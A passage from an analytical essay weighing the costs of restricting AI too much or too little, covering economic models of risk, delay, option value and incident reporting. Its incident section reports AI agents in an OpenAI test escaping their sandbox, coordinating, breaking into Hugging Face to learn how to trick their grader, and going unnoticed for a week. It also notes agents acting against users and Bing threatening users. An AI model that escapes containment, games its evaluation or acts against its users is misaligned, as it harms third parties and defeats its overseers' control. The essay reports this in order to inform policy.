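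Bostrom doesn't retract this in his 2026 paper. He studies a moral view that counts only existing people, leaves the other view for later work, and says that the results don't by themselves support any policy. He also considers concern for family, which may lead grandparents to want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren to want an earlier one for their grandparents, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom distance himself from the reckless policies that his calculations favour. He wants Bostrom to take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis and postpone the other, and he dreads the paper reaching policymakers. Bostrom's surgery comparison makes the restriction easy to overlook, because he uses it to give a general verdict on superintelligence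 without limiting that verdict to one moral view.

Some supporters of faster AI reject the argument from future generations. They argue that nobody can predict the effects of a housing policy over 30 years, so nobody should accept large losses today for the sake of benefits over a billion years. This objection is strong against many claims about the distant future but weaker against claims about extinction, because extinction's main long-term effect is easy to predict. They also argue that AI systems that killed everyone might go on to build their own civilisation, so the disaster would be the deaths of eight billion people rather than the loss of the entire future. This second argument is reassuring only if such a civilisation would be a good replacement for ours.

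They also argue that aeroplanes and anaesthetics became safer mainly because people used them and corrected the faults. Wildavsky made the same case for trial and error. Both arguments apply only when people survive the errors.

The two sides may disagree less about values than about how much safer a delay would make AI. A supporter of faster AI could accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points but reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both judgements follow from the calculation above if AI would end all deaths, since 7.6% of humanity would then die because of a ten-year delay. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, 0.76% would die because of the ten-year delay, and it would be worth accepting even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

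### Forgone growth

A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that legislators overlook the opportunity cost of AI rules, including the products that never appear because of them. It cites projections by Goldman Sachs and other financial institutions that AI could add 2% to 10% to the world's GDP within a few years. In a world economy of roughly $110 trillion, that is $2.2 trillion to $11 trillion a year. A restriction that postponed the whole gain by one year would cause a one-time loss of about that amount.

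At $6.25 million per life, the value used earlier, the loss is equivalent to 350,000 to 1.8 million deaths. This is a great deal of harm, but much less than the 62 million deaths in the most optimistic medical case. The economist Charles Jones similarly found that people should tolerate far more risk from AI if it also reduces mortality.

Lost growth matters more when the danger is smaller than extinction. If a restriction averted a fifth of the loss from the hypothetical $5 trillion disaster described earlier, it would save at most $1 trillion, which wouldn't justify losing even $2.2 trillion of growth. Delaying the whole AI economy therefore makes sense only if it prevents something much worse or averts far more of the loss.

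But few proposals would delay the whole AI economy. Cato mainly criticizes state laws like Colorado's, which it says requires developers and users of AI to identify and reduce potential harms in advance. State legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024, and governors signed fewer than 100. Cato doesn't estimate how much growth these laws would prevent. If a law held back 1% of the projected gain, it would cost between $22 billion and $110 billion a year, which is a serious loss. Businesses can also keep finding uses for existing models while a rule slows the next ones.

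The projections are uncertain too, since the top of the range is five times the bottom. Using them is still more useful than ignoring the loss, because supporters of a rule can test whether it would be worth having at both ends of the range.

### Weaker defences

Restrictions can also leave people exposed to dangers that AI would have reduced. Anthropic argues that AI can now find and exploit software bugs so easily that standard defences are no longer enough. A hospital that can't use the newest model to check its software may be less safe, especially if criminals ignore the restriction. Bostrom raises the same problem about a general pause, which would prolong the time people live with the dangers of existing AI without help from better systems.

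How much a restriction on AI harms cybersecurity depends on whom it affects. If it keeps new models from everyone, attackers and defenders can both keep using older ones. If it applies only to companies that obey the law, while attackers use models whose weights are already public, defenders fall behind. When AI finds a bug, an attacker can exploit it immediately, but the bug stays dangerous until somebody repairs it and users install the repair. A short delay that gave defenders a new model first could therefore make people safer than releasing it to everybody at once. But the delay would do harm if defenders had to wait as long as everyone else while a foreign group built an equivalent model.

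### Falling behind less careful developers

If a careful developer slows down, a less careful one may be the first to build a dangerous system. Suppose a careful company has an 80% chance of building it first, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it does, and a rival has the other 20% chance, with a 30% risk. The overall risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%.

Now suppose the careful company takes extra time and halves its own risk to 5%, but its chance of being first falls to 50%. The overall risk rises to 17.5%, so the precaution has made things worse. If its chance of being first falls only to 70%, the overall risk is 12.5% and the extra time was worthwhile. The break-even point is a 64% chance of being first.

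The result depends on how far ahead the careful company is, and Bostrom thinks the leading developers are only a few months ahead of their competitors. He finds it relatively attractive for a leader to pause and use some of its lead for safety work, because such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But by his estimate the pause could last only months, much less than the year or two that Amodei wants.

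The argument also assumes that the leader is more careful than its rivals, which every leader has a reason to believe about itself. American and Chinese officials can each use it to oppose a pause by pointing to the other country. If both countries were equally careful, it wouldn't matter for safety which one led, although each government might still fear the other's military or economic power. Rivals may also depend on copying the leader's discoveries, in which case slowing the leader would slow them too.

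If the rivals agree to take extra time, the careful company keeps its 80% chance of being first. If its risk falls to 5% and the rival's to 20%, the overall risk is 8%, lower than in any other case. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a limited period, with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres were idle. The obvious danger is that a country could secretly continue and take the lead. He also worries that a strictly enforced worldwide ban could become permanent, because no country would be left where the work could continue.

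## What would be lost by restricting AI too little?

The largest estimated losses, both from slowing AI down and from restricting it too little, depend on AI that nobody has built yet. But existing systems also did some observable harm in 2026.

### The incidents of 2026

The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, which Amodei used as a warning, happened in July while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The AI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an investigation by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which found that 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and that 700 of them joined the attack. The main aim was to learn how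 the program marking their test worked so that they could trick it.

The known damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several company credentials. The company had to rebuild part of its systems but found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on other services.

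OpenAI took a week to notice that its own system had broken into Hugging Face. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. Three days later, it found evidence that the intruder was its own system. If the agents had attacked a hospital, patients could have died during that week.

Experts disagreed about whom to blame. In the Associated Press's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objects that people at OpenAI chose to switch off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, calls the attack the most autonomous hacking by a language model so far. Both experts can be right. If the main failure was careless supervision, a rule requiring better monitoring and isolation would address it, with much less lost than under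 a pause. The incident supports a pause only if companies couldn't contain stronger models even with good supervision. A rule covering only models for sale would have missed the unreleased research model that led the attack.

Restrictions also hindered the defence. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used a model with public weights instead.

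The Hugging Face attack was one of several incidents. According to Dubach, OpenAI said that it was separate from others involving the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests frontier models). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in May METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The agents belonged to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had all volunteered information. Platformer points out that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish so much about the Hugging Face attack. Another company might have been able to keep a similar incident quiet.

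People can also deliberately use AI to attack computers. By the end of August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had signed an open letter warning of a growing threat of AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure, according to CBS News' *Shocking details of OpenAI models' Hugging Face hack*. The warning isn't evidence of how much damage such attacks have done, but Hugging Face concluded from its own experience that AI makes long, multi-step attacks cheaper to run. More people could then afford them, even if models got no better at hacking. More capable models might also get past defences that stop today's attackers.

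### How likely is a catastrophe?

None of these incidents came close to killing everyone, and nobody can calculate the chance of such a disaster from them, so every published figure is somebody's judgement. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that AI had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance that it would end in disaster. Another philosopher, Joseph Carlsmith, put the risk above 10% by 2070. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers published in 2024, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the average was higher. By September 2026, experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 50%, according to *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026).

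There are several reasons to distrust these numbers. The economist Danial Lashkari, discussing Jones's work on AI risk, suggests that the survey's answers reflect overconfidence and how the questions were framed. He quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who thinks many of the questions assumed the existential-risk perspective. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that experts overestimate dangers in their own field, that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy, and that human extinction has a base rate of zero. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else.

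The base-rate argument is the weakest of these, because people can only look back on disasters that somebody survived, and no earlier generation had advanced AI. Ball is right to be suspicious of companies that benefit when their products sound powerful, but Ord was not selling AI. Forecasters can also be wrong in the other direction. In August 2021 a group of them predicted AI's scores on four benchmarks, and by the following June two of the scores were outside the ranges they had been 90% sure of.

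These criticisms are good reasons not to rely on any single estimate, but they don't show that the risk is small. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Some decisions can be made even if the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. For example, a monitoring rule that imposes little burden could be worthwhile at either end of that range. The case for a one-year delay depends more on the estimate. In the most optimistic medical case from the previous section, the delay had to cut the risk by 0.76 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is about three quarters of a 1% risk, which is a lot to expect from one year, but only about a sixty-fifth of a 50% risk.

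### What is avoiding a 1% risk worth?

The economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount worth spending to prevent one expected death. American agencies now put it at about $10 million, so sparing one person a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000. This is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). But it's a single payment to protect the rest of someone's life, so Jones spreads it over the 10 to 20 years before the danger arrives. That gives roughly 5% to 10% of GDP a year, if the money would eliminate the whole risk.

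It probably wouldn't, so Jones adds two assumptions. In his main case, no amount of spending can remove more than half of the 1% risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. If z is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^z

Jones concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. This counts only people alive today. Giving some weight to future generations raises the recommended spending to 29.5% of GDP a year. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

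These results are hard to reconcile with the $100,000 that Jones began with. The table takes his recommended spending and the fall in risk that he says it would bring, and values both at his own prices:

| Case | Best spending per year, for ten years | Total cost per person | Fall in the risk (percentage points) | Value of that fall per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main case** | 15.8% of GDP | $134,000 | 0.33 | $33,000 |
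| **The risk is 2%** | 23.2% | $197,000 | 0.80 | $80,000 |
| **The risk is 0.5%** | 8.3% | $71,000 | 0.11 | $11,000 |
| **Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk** | 5.9% | $50,000 | 0.07 | $7,000 |
| **A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk** | 7.2% | $61,000 | 0.07 | $7,000 |

In every case people would pay more than twice what the protection was worth to them. The March 2025 version of the model appears to measure the value of life in years of income and the cost of spending in ten-year periods, so it counts ten years of spending as one. If the units matched, the first dollar of spending in the main case would bring about 41 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend would be zero. By a rough calculation, fewer than a quarter of the simulations would then justify any spending.

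This weakens Jones's conclusion but not his method. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs each American about $8,500. At $10 million per life, that is worth paying if it lowers the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points:

| Risk without the spending | Share of the risk that the spending must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 85% |
| 1% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.85% |

Under Jones's assumptions, spending 1% of GDP would remove about 3.3% of the risk. That is too little to justify the spending if the risk is 1%, but enough if it is 5%, the lower of the survey's two medians. So the spending can still be justified without counting future generations, but only for someone who thinks the risk is a few times larger than in Jones's main case or that safety work is more effective than he assumes.

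He had no data on how effectively spending reduces AI risk. A year of American GDP is about $29 trillion, and the first few billion would probably do more good per dollar than the last. For example, OpenAI might have caught its agents much sooner with better monitoring, which doesn't cost trillions.

Lashkari admires the paper's boldness but doubts that anyone knows what the money would buy. He says most proposals for reducing AI risk would affect how quickly companies develop AI, so safety spending can't be neatly separated from slowing down. The model also treats extinction as equivalent to the deaths of everyone alive, and leaves out catastrophes that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or a dangerous concentration of power. Including these would make protection more valuable. Lashkari adds that people will learn more about the danger as they use AI, while Jones's model has a single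 decision at the start. That could favour spending less now, unless disaster strikes before people have learned enough to prevent it.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. They want to show that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They think no democracy could keep a policy that gave future people overwhelming weight, because it would demand too much sacrifice from living voters.

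One estimate combines Ord's 10% figure for AI with 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. This gives at least a 17% chance over a century that one of the three will kill five billion people or more, or about 1.85% per decade. An average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of protections that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for a decade reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About four fifths of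 the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley actually expect the package to lower the risk by 0.5 points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

The 0.1-point reduction is a judgement too. They defend it by imagining a thousand worlds like ours and asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That seems believable for the whole package, but most of the money is for pandemic measures such as better protective equipment, vaccines and monitoring waste water for new germs. Only about $10 billion is for AI, for research on safety and governance.

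On their cautious figures, that $10 billion would be worth spending if it cut the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Nobody could measure such a small change, but Ord's estimate implies a risk from AI of about 1% per decade, and the research would only have to remove 1/680 of that risk. Because the risk itself is not tiny on this estimate, the argument avoids the earlier problem of tiny probabilities. Someone who thinks AI has practically no chance of killing billions of people would still reject it. For anyone who puts the risk near 1%, the argument is a strong case for research, but it doesn't show that a government should hold back any model.

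### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In his 2025 model, Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on safety. In his earlier model, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asks how long people should keep using a technology that makes them richer but might kill them all.

Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. In the version that Lashkari summarises, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what a person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so it makes sense to continue. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

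When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Solving the model for three cases gives:

| Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| An eighth as much | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

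If each doubling of consumption improves people's lives by the same amount, they will accept a large risk to consume more. But if there is a limit to how much money can improve life, even infinite wealth wouldn't justify a risk above one in seven. Jones used the second assumption in his 2025 paper.

Lashkari presents evidence that points the other way. Studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income suggest that an extra dollar keeps more than half its value when consumption doubles. With his figures, stopping is never optimal in the model, and people would accept near-certain extinction in exchange for growth. But those studies cover only today's incomes, so they are poor evidence of how much someone 50 times richer would value more income, and few people would accept the policy that follows from them. A supporter of faster AI who relies on economic growth alone needs to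 defend an assumption about how much people that rich would value more income. Longer lives are a stronger reason to take risks, because an extra year of life loses value more slowly than an extra dollar.

### Spending is not the same as restricting

Even if people would pay $8,500 each to reduce the danger, a government could spend the money on safety research or computer security without restricting any model. Jones himself raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

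The same test can still be applied to a restriction once its cost has been estimated. If a restriction held back 2% of GDP for one year, the low end of the growth projections in the previous section, Americans would lose about $1,700 each. To justify that loss at $10 million per life, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.017 percentage points. But if the same restriction postponed the end of all deaths by a year, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.76 points, about 45 times as much. So estimates of willingness to pay can fairly easily support a restriction that costs only money, but they give much weaker support to one that would delay major cures, unless it would also make AI much safer.

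Spending also has limits. OpenAI could have spent more on monitoring in July, and a government grant wouldn't have made it do so. When a developer gains from taking a risk that falls mostly on other people, someone may have to require the precaution as well as pay for it.

### The comparison with Covid

Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a benchmark. The disease had a death rate of about 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activities to avoid it. If AI is at least as dangerous, he suggests, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

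The comparison shows that people will give up a lot to avoid a small risk of death. It doesn't show that they gave up the right amount, and Jones says there is little sense that they did. Lashkari adds that Covid caused deaths that people could count and had fairly clear costs. People who stayed at home in 2020 knew what they were avoiding, whereas someone who gives up 4% of their income for AI safety would have to trust experts about both the danger and the remedy.

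Other writers use Covid as a warning against overreaction. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* places AI in a series of failed panics, alongside 1960s predictions of worldwide famine. It also mocks a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, because Covid killed seven million in three years. That figure includes only reported deaths, and the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021, so the prediction was not so foolish. A list of failed predictions is also no more representative than the earlier lists of false alarms.

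In February 2026, RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* complained that people who compared AI with the early days of Covid couldn't explain how the harm would happen, beyond job losses. Asking for an explanation was fair, and the Hugging Face attack provided part of one. It showed how agents could get out of a test and attack another company's computers, though not how such an attack would lead to extinction.

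Lind (2026) argues in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that rushed regulation is bad and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI's dangers. He thinks governments should regulate AI's uses in medicine, commerce and defence separately instead of treating it as one technology. He supports this by citing President Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. But Khan only wrote that officials should enforce existing laws "alongside" any new efforts, which leaves room for new rules.

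Lind's approach suits a hiring program or a medical device, where an existing agency knows the field and victims can sue. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because the research model behind it was not a product in any industry. A court might make OpenAI pay for the damage, but after a large enough disaster no company could pay and there might be nobody left to sue.

The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* argues that governments acting to prevent a catastrophe can present their failures as necessities and make other people bear the consequences, and that Covid gives little reason to expect regulators to resist doing this. This is a reason to be wary of giving officials broad emergency powers over AI, but a much weaker argument against requiring a developer to find out within hours, instead of a week, that its agents have broken into another company.

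## Which mistake is easier to correct later?

The break-even formula treats each decision as final, but governments can sometimes withdraw an AI system that turns out to be dangerous or lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary. If one of these is much easier than the other, an unsure government has a reason to risk the mistake that is easier to correct.

### The value of keeping a choice open

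Suppose people will want a new AI system for two years. If it is safe, it will bring $10 billion of benefits a year. If it is dangerous, it will do $20 billion more harm than good each year. It has a 30% chance of being dangerous, just below the break-even probability of 10 / (10 + 20), or 33%. Releasing it looks slightly better than banning it, with an average gain of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or $1 billion a year.

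Now suppose researchers will know by the end of the first year whether the system is dangerous. A government that waits can then release the system if it is safe and withhold it if it isn't, for an expected gain of 0.7 × $10 billion, or $7 billion. A government that releases it immediately and can't take it back has an expected gain of $2 billion over the two years. Waiting is therefore worth $5 billion more, even though immediate release passed the break-even test.

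Economists use the term *option value* for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Two 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that a calculation based only on average outcomes leaves out this value. Arrow and Fisher were thinking of wilderness that can't be restored after development.

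The best policy changes with the assumptions:

| Policy | Expected value over two years |
|---|---|
| Release now, and withdraw the system after a year if it is dangerous | $8 billion |
| Wait a year, then release the system if it is safe | $7 billion |
| Wait a year, but officials lift the restriction on a safe system only half the time | $3.5 billion |
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | $2 billion |
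| Wait a year, learn nothing and release anyway | $1 billion |
| Ban permanently | 0 |

Option value can therefore favour either side. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, and nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused human extinction. But deaths during a pause are also irreversible, and in the most optimistic medical case a year's delay would lead to 62 million of them. A restriction loses benefits only while it is in force, so the losses are limited if it is temporary but keep growing if it outlives its purpose.

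In the example, if officials would always lift an unnecessary restriction, immediate release is better only when the chance of being able to withdraw a dangerous system is above 83%. If they would lift it only half the time, the chance has to be above just 25%. So people who agree about the danger can disagree about whether to wait, because they have different views on how likely officials are to lift an unnecessary restriction.

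### How fast should a risky technology spread?

A government can also let some industries use a technology before others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, after which it does more harm than good in every sector that uses it. Some sectors can then switch back, but others can't. Schools might be a sector that can't, if they were unable to give up chatbots even after finding that pupils learned less.

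Their worked example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, so each quiet year makes people a little more confident. Half of the sectors using the technology when disaster strikes would be stuck with it, and the yearly damage would be between one and five times what they produce. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. The least dangerous sectors should switch first. Solving the model's formula gives the share that should have switched by each date:

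| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors using the technology if it improves by 2.6% a year | If it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Acemoglu and Lensman find, surprisingly, that a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. One reason is that they assume a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. The other is that faster growth puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay matters less.

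The dates depend heavily on the assumptions. If every sector could switch back, all of them should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. If 5% of sectors would be stuck instead of 50%, the slower-growing technology should reach every sector in about 15 years instead of 43. If a disaster would arrive within five years on average, years without one would be better evidence of safety, and full adoption should take about 21 years. The two technologies also start out equally productive in the model, so delaying at first loses little. If the new one started out 50% more productive, about 12% of sectors should adopt it immediately and the rest within 29 years. The case for gradual adoption holds in all but the first of these variations, but "40 to 60 years" is not a forecast for AI.

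Acemoglu and Lensman also find that unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using it would slow them down, but a single tax for every sector couldn't correct the order in which sectors adopt it. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be very profitable for a social media company and very bad for a democracy. They show that barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date, while leaving the others free, can be better than no regulation. They call this a *regulatory sandbox*, although the term more often means a supervised trial, limited in size and length, before a decision on general release.

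### What if people learn only by using AI?

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anybody uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans thinks this assumption explains much of their caution. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he assumes instead that harms are discovered only when people use AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

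If a release is easy to reverse, it can make sense to release a system that is expected to do more harm than good at first. Suppose the system in the two-year example has a 40% chance of being dangerous. The first year loses $2 billion on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20). But it shows whether the system is safe, and if the system is used in the second year only when it is safe, that year gains $6 billion on average (0.6 × 10). The trial is worth running whenever the chance of danger is below 50%, compared with 33% if the release can't be reversed.

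If a release is irreversible, the best policy can be to release the system to only some people at first. If the chance of danger is again 30% and the chance of discovering it equals the share of people using the system, the government should give about 58% of people access in the first year. This is worth about $3 billion, compared with $2 billion for a full release and $1 billion for waiting without learning anything. If closer monitoring gave a trial with a tenth of the users a 90% chance of revealing the danger, the trial would be worth about $6 billion.

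Which model fits AI better depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can't easily show how a hiring program will affect applicants across a whole country, so Gans's assumption is reasonable there, and a company can usually correct the program. The assumption is much less suitable for loss of control. A test of OpenAI's agents revealed a good deal about that danger before the company had released the most capable model involved. If the first serious failure could be irreversible, there may be no second period in which to use the lesson.

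### Would a pause teach researchers anything?

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been like a year of waiting without learning in the two-year example. He compares studying the models of that time to learn how to make powerful AI safe with experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

He is probably right about what researchers could have learned, but other people could also have used the time. The open letter that proposed the 2023 pause, which Gans quotes, called for using the six months to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. Governments could also have hired and trained inspectors. Neither task required models that could break into computers. Amodei himself says that slowing down now would give society more time to discuss how to use AI, and slowing down in 2023 would have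 done so too.

His reasoning also doesn't show when a pause would be best. Researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's, and more still from the following year's. Choosing when to pause means weighing those lessons against the danger of building the stronger models, and Amodei thinks that danger could become severe within 6 to 12 months.

He also expects a lot from a short delay. Lifland doubts that researchers will know with high confidence how to control superintelligence within a year or two, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. If Lifland is right, a one-year delay would give a government only part of the information it was waiting for. The 14-day waiting period Anthropic has adopted would provide much less. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) can "hardly find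 words" for how inadequate he thinks it is.

### When delay multiplies the damage

So far, waiting has left the government able to act later, but some dangers grow until action no longer works. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* gives the example of closing a border, which can keep a disease out of a country when there are few cases abroad but does little once the disease is spreading inside. A government that waits for complete information may therefore get it too late to use it, and the case for a strong measure can weaken even as the danger becomes more certain.

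Suppose a fault in a trading program does $1 million of damage in its first month, and the monthly damage doubles every month after that. A guardrail that would prevent this damage costs $10 million a month. Over six months, the damage adds up to $63 million and the guardrail would cost $60 million, which is nearly the same. Over a year, the damage adds up to about $4.1 billion and the guardrail would cost $120 million.

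Even though the damage keeps doubling, a regulator who could see it and stop it at once would do best to wait until the fifth month, when the damage first exceeds the monthly cost of the guardrail. The case for acting earlier depends on the damage being hard to see or hard to stop.

AI could do both kinds of damage. Many products run on the same few models, so one flaw can affect all of them at once, and repairs may be slow if power or water companies depend on those products. But a model that a laboratory keeps on an isolated computer has few ways to spread harm. *Lessons from complexity theory* suggests looking at how closely a system connects to others before deciding how early to act, and sometimes acting on the interim results of a safety test. This is sensible, but the paper's argument relies on an analogy with epidemics, and the paper doesn't measure how quickly AI's harms grow.

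### Waiting for evidence

Governments often say they will restrict AI when there is enough evidence. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, and said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this standard can be self-defeating, because some of the missing evidence will exist only if a law requires companies to produce it.

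Companies have reasons not to voluntarily produce evidence about the dangers of their models. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Lawyers also commonly advise companies to be careful about describing dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A developer that follows this advice may have less evidence about its own models than it could easily have gathered.

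Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers can do with AI, such as by banning a use. *Process* rules govern how developers go about it, such as by making them register their largest models, assess risks or report accidents. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, which are meant to reduce it. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, and in February 2025 they found nine fully in place in the European Union and only one in the United States.

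Casper and colleagues' argument is convincing for measures that demand little of companies. Registering a harmless model takes a company some staff time, but an agency can't test a model it doesn't know exists. The main worry is that the information will lead to unnecessary restrictions later. Casper and colleagues concede that such "regulatory creep" happens, but reply that officials would still have to find the evidence persuasive. That is only partly reassuring, because a register of accidents contains no record of the people AI has helped. Officials who saw only the register could become too cautious, for the same reason that drug regulators sometimes do.

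They also point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote a well-known call for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the article's claims carefully, but they don't show that the claims are wrong. The article's demand for strong evidence applies to "highly committal" policies, so it would still allow most of the 15 measures.

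American law has since moved in their direction. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, though Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds it legally uncertain which incidents they must report. In September 2026, after several incidents of AI systems acting against instructions, Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). So a government can partly correct an underreaction within two years, at least when the warning is public and the damage is small.

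### The case for waiting

The economist John Cochrane thinks governments should respond to AI's problems as they occur. On a 2026 Cato Institute podcast, he attacked a statement by hundreds of economists and technologists who wanted policymakers to "act now" to understand and steer AI. Like Wildavsky, he trusts trial and error. Early aeroplanes were dangerous too, he says, but no regulator told Orville Wright how to set the flaps. In a 2024 essay, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he had already named Acemoglu's caution as an example of the thinking he opposes.

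This is good advice about job losses, the statement's main concern. Unemployment figures appear every month, and a government can help workers after they lose their jobs. It would be much harder to write a sensible rule for jobs that AI might eliminate in ten years. But early aeroplanes, unlike frontier AI, mostly endangered the people who chose to fly them.

Cochrane also wants anyone who proposes a rule to first identify a market failure, a reason why companies and customers acting in their own interests would get a bad result. Acemoglu and Lensman's model contains one, because companies bear only part of the damage they cause, and the Hugging Face attack is a real example of one.

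Early rules can also make the danger harder to understand. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), an engineer who blogs as prof serious fears that uncertainty will justify restrictions that prevent the experiments needed to reduce it. Developers also build their systems around the rules, prof serious adds, so a bad rule can shape a technology long after its repeal. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly argues for relying on the common law, the general principles that judges apply to disputes over any technology. It warns that laws written for a new technology protect established companies and soon go out of date.

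But the blog prof serious does propose an observatory that would collect reports of accidents and near misses, and could quickly call in officials with the power to restrict a system. Casper and colleagues want much of the same information. The two sides differ mainly over whether the law should already require developers to supply it.

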